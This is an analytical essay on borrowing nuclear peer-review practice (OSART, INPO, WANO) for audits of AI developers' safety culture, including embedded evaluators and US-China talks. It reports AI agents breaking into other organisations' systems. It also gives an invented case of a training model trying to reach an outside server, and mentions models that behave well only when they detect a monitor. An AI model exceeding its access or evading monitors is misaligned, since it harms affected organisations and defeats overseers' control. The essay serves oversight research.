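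Their description makes OSART sound more thorough than it usually is. They write that the teams survey staff and examine attitudes towards safety, citing an IAEA guide to self-assessment. An ordinary OSART mission covers only what reviewers can observe and gives no score. If a developer needed a high score to release a product, its staff would have even more reason to hide weaknesses than the staff of a plant that INPO grades.

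Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose putting such assessments into a treaty covering any developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Government AI safety institutes would test the models, and accredited private bodies would audit the company's security and governance, including its safety culture. Governments would have to halt a model's development if the institutes found its risks unacceptable.

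Scholefield and colleagues argue that AI developers should accept governance audits because other high-risk industries already do. They also cite a suggestion that private bodies could do these audits, since they need less sensitive information than tests of a model's inner workings. They do not say whether the auditors would come from another country.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a review of an AI company should cover. They want auditors to check the company's claims about safety and security, and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would need access to information the company does not publish.

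They argue that an audit can be accurate about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company. A developer runs many models at once, including unreleased ones that its own staff use, and the auditors may see only the best-behaved ones. Reviewers at Paks who watched only the control room would likewise have missed the contractor's cleaning tank. A company may also change a model's tools or filters after the audit, or protect its public product well while leaving the model itself easy to steal.

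To avoid these mistakes, auditors would also look at the company's computing hardware and at how it makes decisions. They would read release checklists and records of concerns that staff had raised with managers. They would then interview people in several departments to find out whether decisions really follow the written policy. A habit of cutting corners might come up in these interviews. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditors have to take on trust:

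| Level | Time | What the auditors could see | Could companies use it in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents, and key staff | Yes, and a few had tried it |
| 2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Decision records, past incidents, parts of the training data, and staff across departments | Nearly; the authors expected it to be ready by mid-2026 |
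| 3, high assurance | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and any area of concern | No |
| 4, very high assurance | Continuous | Enough to detect a company that is actively deceiving the auditors | No |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at the lower levels are good at catching honest mistakes but less likely to catch fraud. This matters for safety culture because a company with a bad safety culture may not be honest with its auditors.

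Their reasons would be familiar to a nuclear operator. People who work closely together stop questioning each other, and managers may press a safety team to approve a product in time for its launch. One bad accident can also set back the whole industry, and they cite Three Mile Island as an example. Some of the more than forty authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and could expect more work if companies adopted the plan. The paper discloses its authors' employers and proposes a body to supervise the auditors.

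### An IAEA or an INPO for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", which would usually set standards, monitor compliance and verify agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the comparison by arguing that frontier training is expensive, physical and concentrated in perhaps five to ten large companies. Many steps in making the hardware depend on only one to three firms, whereas at least six manufacturers make each export-controlled nuclear good.

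This is a better argument for inspecting chips than for reviewing how people work. In Hatz's survey, the lessons about safety culture come from a separate, fairly new group of works on domestic regulation. She does not discuss invited reviews by foreign specialists, which belong to neither group.

Critics of the analogy point out that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies dominate AI, and that governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ, because it can help people avoid a bad policy or consider an ambitious one. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but she also says that copying a nuclear institution directly would require the fields to be more alike, so anyone who wants to copy OSART or INPO still has to answer the critics.

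Two proposals come close to an "INPO for AI". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers what insurers could do about frontier AI and presents American nuclear power as an "unusually effective case of industry self-regulation". It emphasises that INPO's inspections affect what plants pay for insurance from NEIL, and that federal regulators provide an important check. AI companies could copy this only if they found a willing insurer, and Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harm from AI.

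The other proposal, published by the legal affairs site Lawfare, is modeled on FINRA, the American brokers' industry body, which makes binding rules under government supervision. Nearly all the major AI developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates some of their work on risk. The proposal would make membership compulsory, give the forum legal powers and put it under government oversight. The forum would then be stricter than WANO, whose members can leave, and probably harder to extend to companies in other countries.

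### What outsiders had seen by the summer of 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models. This is the closest AI developers have come to a peer review, since each company's reviewers did much the same job as the people whose work they were checking. But the reviewers assessed only the models, and did not spend time at the other company watching how its staff decide whether a model is ready.

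Two outside reviews went a little further and judged the company's reasoning as well as its product. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its own models would commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest level of their scale. Other outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

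METR's next case began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research documented the incident, and METR then began investigating cases in which Anthropic's models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR proposes to investigate such incidents by reading the agents' transcripts, interviewing employees, and studying whether training had encouraged the behaviour. The interviews and the study of training can reveal something about the company. But such an investigation starts from a known failure, as the IAEA's did at Paks, so it reveals little about risks that have not yet caused one.

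By then, the heads of the companies were asking for more outside scrutiny, though again mostly of models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI over five weeks that summer. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, all three wanted independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release, and a single body to set standards and certify that companies met them. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have.

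### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. He said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

On 29 September, President Trump presented a voluntary accord at the White House, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. "Safety practices" is broad enough to include how a company is run. But the accord left questions of funding, access and reporting unanswered, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the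 spotlight* (2026).

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work, and it and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

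As late as 5 October, both companies were also seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators would publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to stop an evaluator from working at two developers at once.

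Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve whole reports. Anthropic's distinction is understandable, since a new evaluator may not know what is sensitive, but it also means that evaluators have to earn the company's trust before they can criticise it freely.

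### METR at Anthropic, Apollo at OpenAI

The first detailed terms came within weeks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

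| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | The level of risk, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Access | Roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use; employees may share information with METR as with a colleague | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
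| Publication | METR can publish its analyses, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, which must include the questions Apollo could not assess |
| What the company can remove | Passages in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| If the evaluator objects | METR can say publicly that the cuts are excessive, without revealing what they contained | Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

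METR's arrangement is the closest thing yet to an outside review of how an AI developer works, because it explicitly covers the company's practices. Anthropic withholds customer data, privileged exchanges with its lawyers and, in most cases, the architecture of its models, but none of these exclusions would stop METR from learning how managers respond to a warning.

Apollo has a narrower task. It will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that the models have not tried to do so inside OpenAI. Checking them will show how well OpenAI monitors its own systems. But Apollo could confirm all four claims even at a company whose employees were afraid to report problems.

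thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that selected access falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked for less. They are also only a first phase, and OpenAI could widen the access later.

Some critics think the teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his point is reasonable for an audit of a whole lab, though weaker for a review with a limited subject. Six people working for four months put in about two and a half times as much labour as a full OSART team of 16 does during its visit.

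### What employees can tell the evaluators

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction matters a great deal for reviewing safety culture. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. Apollo can probably check a technical claim, such as whether a monitoring system was switched on, against the records. But if several employees say they are afraid to raise concerns, there may be no record to check, and OpenAI's managers would have to confirm an accusation against themselves. OSART reviewers have a similar problem when they need a plant's staff to agree to the facts.

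In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. According to CNBC, OpenAI disputed this account and said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

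The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A company can have a genuine security reason for dismissing someone who talks to evaluators. But whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious, and an evaluator arriving the following month would need to know how many. Interviews would be the obvious way to find out, but under Apollo's terms, it could publish the answer only if OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence supported it.

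### Reviews across borders

The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and Scholefield and colleagues take this as a sign that such cooperation can work. Companies have also shared internal documents in a few collaborations with government institutes. But the joint tests examined only the models, and Britain and the United States are allies that trust each other more than most countries do.

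In none of these reviews did a team from one country examine a developer in a rival country. No Chinese team appears to have examined how an American developer works, or the other way round. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, foreigners can test it without an invitation, but they learn little about the developer. It may also be unclear whom to invite. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official AI safety institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

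Hatz describes a 2024 study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with its rivals the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex safety technologies required more trust between the two sides, because explaining them could expose sensitive information.

AI developers are already nervous about sharing such information with reviewers from their own country. According to Clubic, Anthropic usually withholds its models' architecture even from METR's embedded team, which has signed binding agreements, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic would have much more to fear from foreign reviewers whose government wants its own companies to catch up. A foreign team could learn how Anthropic handles warnings and incidents without seeing the architecture, but even METR has had access to Anthropic's practices for only a few weeks.

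## What would carry over to cross-border review of AI developers

A team of foreign reviewers could learn a good deal about an AI developer by watching its staff for two weeks. The nuclear reviewers' methods of observing work, reading documents and asking questions would need little change, but the arrangements around the visit would be harder to copy. Nuclear operators had an established body to invite, colleagues who were mostly not rivals, agreed standards and, in some countries, a regulator or insurer who cared about the result.

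### Who would ask, and why

A nuclear operator requests an OSART mission from the IAEA through its government. An AI developer that wanted foreign reviewers would have no equivalent body to ask. It could arrange a review itself, as Anthropic did with METR, but it would then be choosing its own reviewers and negotiating their terms. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. A cross-border programme would also need standard terms, probably set by a small secretariat that recruits the teams and employs their leaders. Government AI safety institutes could run the programme jointly, although a developer might worry about what the institutes' staff would tell ministers at home.

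A large AI developer does not need aid, as some nuclear hosts do, but it wants to sell to foreign hospitals and ministries, which cannot see how it is run. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments make audits part of their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. If several governments did this and accepted the same review, a developer would have a commercial reason to ask for it.

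Foreign governments also have a reason to want these reviews. Hong Kong worried about Daya Bay because the plant was nearby, but an AI system can do damage at any distance. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. An Australian official who wants to know how OpenAI handles such incidents relies mostly on what the company chooses to say. The government might have more confidence in the answer if an Australian sat on a review team.

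### Reviewers who work for competitors

The people best qualified to review a frontier developer work at other frontier developers. Most utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer who learned how another utility maintained its pumps usually could not use that knowledge to take its customers. But an AI researcher who learns a better training method while reviewing a competitor could use it at his own company the following week.

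Competition law is another difficulty. The United States and the European Union prohibit rival companies from agreeing to restrict output, and the authorities may treat an exchange of commercial plans as a sign of such an agreement. If a reviewer from Google DeepMind advises OpenAI to delay a model until it has done more tests, the delay helps Google DeepMind even if the advice is sound. Lawyers could keep prices and customers out of the reviewers' notes and ask the authorities for approval in advance, but they could not exclude release dates, because a team that examines release decisions has to know when the models were due for release.

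Former employees would be safer reviewers than current ones. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move in either direction between the industry and audit work. But they define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best, so someone who has waited a year may know only the previous generation of systems. This matters less for a review of working practices, because managers' habits probably change more slowly than the models do.

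Reviews of AI developers would also have to drop the IAEA's requirement of five years in a supervisory post, because few people have supervised frontier AI work for that long. Wahlström and colleagues' idea of borrowing safety managers from airlines and hospitals is more promising for AI developers than it was for nuclear plants. These managers could not judge a training method, but they would know the signs that a junior employee is afraid to stop a job.

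Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. A potential buyer may be a competitor, so companies evidently accept the risk of sharing secrets when they have enough to gain.

### What standard to use

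OSART findings rest on the IAEA's safety standards, but AI has no operating standard that developers and governments everywhere accept.

The nearest candidate is probably the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily, as one way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most capable models to allocate responsibility for serious risks, report serious incidents and promote a healthy risk culture. A reviewer could cite these passages much as an OSART reviewer cites the broad requirement to foster a strong safety culture. But an American or Chinese host may not want foreigners to judge it by European rules, and Meta declined to sign the code when it came out.

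The other candidates are the safety frameworks that leading developers write for themselves. A company cannot easily object when reviewers hold it to its own promises, and the IAEA tells its reviewers to look for gaps between promise and practice. But a company that promises little will do well. A developer that promised to halt training after every serious alert could get a worse report than one that promised only to discuss the alert. A company can also rewrite its framework before the reviewers arrive.

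A cross-border programme could begin with a short list of practices that few developers would dispute in principle, such as having somebody on duty at all hours who can stop a training run. The list would leave a lot out at first, but the reviews could improve it. One benefit of OSART missions, according to the IAEA, is that its staff learn where the safety standards need strengthening.

### What the reviewers could watch

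Most of the work at an AI developer happens on screens, so reviewers would learn less from touring the building than they would from touring a power plant. The table lists four subjects that a review team could still observe directly.

| Subject | What to watch | What to read | What could mislead the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | The meeting at which managers decide whether a model is ready | Test results, checklists and objections for the last three releases | Managers may have settled the matter before the meeting |
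| Incidents | Staff dealing with alerts on an evening shift | Six months of alerts, with the time of each response | The monitors may miss the worst behaviour |
| Staff concerns | A safety team explaining a worry to a product's managers | What managers did about each written concern | Some employees may not dare to write anything down |
| Stopping a training run | A drill in which the engineer on duty has to decide | Who has permission to stop a run, and who has used it | People may act more boldly in a drill than on a real night |

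Reviewers would have better records at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant, because the developer's messages and system logs are already timestamped. A reviewer could trace a warning from the engineer who first wrote it to the manager who received it, and see whether the manager replied. Employees who expect this may discuss sensitive matters by phone instead of in writing.

Developers also release models often enough that a review team could time its visit to a release. A host that preferred a quieter fortnight for the visit would resist this, so the secretariat should insist on it.

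The team should also ask who else does work that affects safety. The IAEA now offers OSART reviews to "closely related organizations", such as large maintenance contractors. A review of this kind would have been useful at Paks. An AI developer may rely on an outside company to test its models or run its computers, and an incident can start at that company even if the developer's own staff follow every rule.

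### An invented visit to one developer

In this invented example, a company called Tarn trains large AI models and has asked for a review of how it handles incidents. Eight reviewers come for two weeks, none of them from Tarn's country or employed by a competitor. Two used to work at other developers, and two work for government AI safety institutes. The other four have managed safety at an airline, a hospital, a chemical company and a nuclear plant.

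On the third evening, one of them sits with the engineer watching a large training run. At 21:40, a monitor raises its highest-level alert because the model, which is practising computer tasks, has tried to reach an outside server. Tarn's policy allows the engineer on duty to pause the run without asking anyone. Instead, he opens a ticket and messages the head of research, who is asleep. She wakes up, reads the message and, at 00:50, tells him to pause the run.

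The reviewer says nothing during these three hours. A visitor to Tarn cannot easily tell whether an attempted connection is the kind of immediate danger that would lead an OSART reviewer to intervene. A real programme would have to decide this beforehand, perhaps by having the reviewer alert the team leader, who could call Tarn's management.

One slow response could be an accident, so the team spends the next few days looking for a pattern. It then writes the finding in the OSART form:

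| Part of the finding | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Fundamental overall problem | Engineers on duty do not always promptly pause a training run after an alert of the highest grade. |
| Supporting facts | During the visit, a run continued for 3 hours and 10 minutes after such an alert. Tarn had 14 of these alerts in the previous six months, and engineers waited for a manager's approval in 11 cases. Four of the six engineers interviewed thought they needed approval. Two of the six lacked the system permission to pause a run. Tarn's weekly report lists every pause under "lost computing time". |
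| Safety consequence | A model could continue dangerous behaviour for hours after Tarn's monitors have detected it. |
| Recommendation | Tarn should ensure that engineers on duty promptly pause a training run after an alert of the highest grade. |
| Basis | The paragraph of the agreed standard on authority to stop a training run |

Tarn would decide how to carry out the recommendation. The managers could correct the permissions in an afternoon. The weekly report is harder to fix because it reflects what the managers care about. An engineer who reads it may reasonably conclude that pausing a run counts against him.

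Tarn's managers reply that 12 of the 14 alerts were false alarms and that each pause is expensive. The team adds the number to its notes because it is true, but keeps the finding because the engineers did not know which alerts were false when they decided to wait. The frequent false alarms may also explain why people have stopped taking the highest grade seriously.

A follow-up after 12 to 18 months would be too late at a company that may have replaced its whole monitoring system by then. Two reviewers could return after three months and hold a drill on a night shift without telling the engineers. They should not accept a new training course as proof that the problem is solved, since the engineers might still wake the head of research first.

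### Confidentiality and pressure

Tarn could ignore all this. Whether it would depends on who reads the report and what they can do about it.

Like nuclear companies, AI developers depend to some extent on each other's safety, since a disaster at one could lead governments to restrict them all. But a developer may also gain customers and staff when a rival gets into trouble, which a utility usually did not. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A favourable review could also increase the risk if managers took it as permission to hurry.

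AI developers have no counterpart to NEIL, the mutual insurer that made INPO membership hard to refuse. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks, and governments have not yet decided on those requests. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly and to require the developers they buy from to have explicit cover. An insurer that had to pay for an AI accident would at least have a reason to ask for a cross-border review.

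The regulator is probably the most important part missing in the United States. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The European Union can fine developers under its AI Act, but it is not the American companies' home regulator and cannot easily watch their daily work.

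This leaves the company's own directors. At Peach Bottom, INPO made more progress once it addressed the board, although the regulator had already closed the plant. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a shortened version to everyone else. In a cross-border review, the host's government should receive the full report, but the reviewers' governments should not. If they did, the host would have good reason to regard the team as spies. The public version could still include the problem, consequence and recommendation from Tarn's finding, because none of these would help a competitor build a better model.

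### Objections to using the nuclear model

In the four years between WANO reviews, an AI developer may replace its models, its tools and much of its management. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They would reserve periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as safety culture. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would track the fastest changes. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

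Four years between visits would still be too long for the slow part, but annual visits look feasible. If the frontier is five to ten large companies, reviewing each one every year would take at most about twice as many missions a year as the OSART programme has averaged. Reviews after an incident would be harder to staff, because an AI secretariat would need people who could travel within days. Even the small team that went to Kori after its blackout took almost four months to arrive.

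A more serious objection is that the main danger may lie in the AI system itself, as it did in the design basis at Fukushima. Tarn's engineers could learn to pause every run within a minute and still train a model that behaves well only when it detects a monitor. Reviewers of working practices would not discover this. Nuclear reviewers could leave the design to a national regulator, although Japan's regulator checked it badly. Many AI developers have no equivalent authority checking their models. A review of practices should therefore accompany technical testing and never replace it.

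Reviewers could still ask Tarn what nobody asked TEPCO: whether anyone at the company has estimated a danger greater than its safeguards can handle, and what the company is doing while it checks that estimate. Even without understanding the model, a team can notice that a researcher wrote such an estimate in March and that no manager had replied by June.

Critics might also say that a developer would use a good report as advertising, much as Kozloduy's managers did with a mild review. The secretariat could forbid a host to quote praise unless the host also publishes every finding. The secretariat should also avoid giving scores, because a company can put a score in a press release without explaining what the reviewers looked at. Some hosts would still truthfully say only that foreign experts had visited, and this would impress people who don't know how little a visit means.

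Finally, governments may fear espionage, though reviewers of safety culture do not need a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or the details of how the company trained it. Secrecy may also protect less than governments hope. Hatz cites Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which concluded that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, key AI ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. But the likelihood of some leaks is a poor reason to risk more, and a skilled reviewer could learn a lot from lunchtime conversation. Allies might accept this risk from each other, but the United States and China would find it much harder to accept.

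### Would the United States and China invite each other?

The American and Chinese governments have at least agreed to talk. Meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, their leaders decided on an AI dialogue, and officials held the first round in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries would hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). During that visit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also spoke of a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Both sides could discuss this comfortably because it concerned the behaviour of third parties.

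In September, Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. Days later, the governments announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions visits to companies.

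Bessent went a little further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Of the official American statements, this comes closest to peer review, since people who compare how they test models may eventually want to watch each other do it. The exchange could also be the start of a common standard.

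The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. But VOA reported that no written statement included this agreement, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its planned November session.

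Many other events that month suggested the opposite. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent describes America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official who read this would probably suspect that American reviewers had come to measure that lead.

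Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. He may be underestimating the effect of a shared emergency, since Soviet-designed plants opened to foreign teams soon after Chernobyl. Without such an emergency, an American developer looks very unlikely to invite a Chinese team in the next few years, or a Chinese developer an American one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents.

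Smaller steps are more plausible. American and Chinese safety specialists could begin with exchange visits, as WANO did in Eastern Europe, and watch each other run an incident drill with a fictional model. Later, a team from third countries could review one developer on each side against the same short list, and give each report only to that developer and its government. At Fangjiashan, China accepted a team leader from an American laboratory, probably in part because it had invited an international agency and not the United States.
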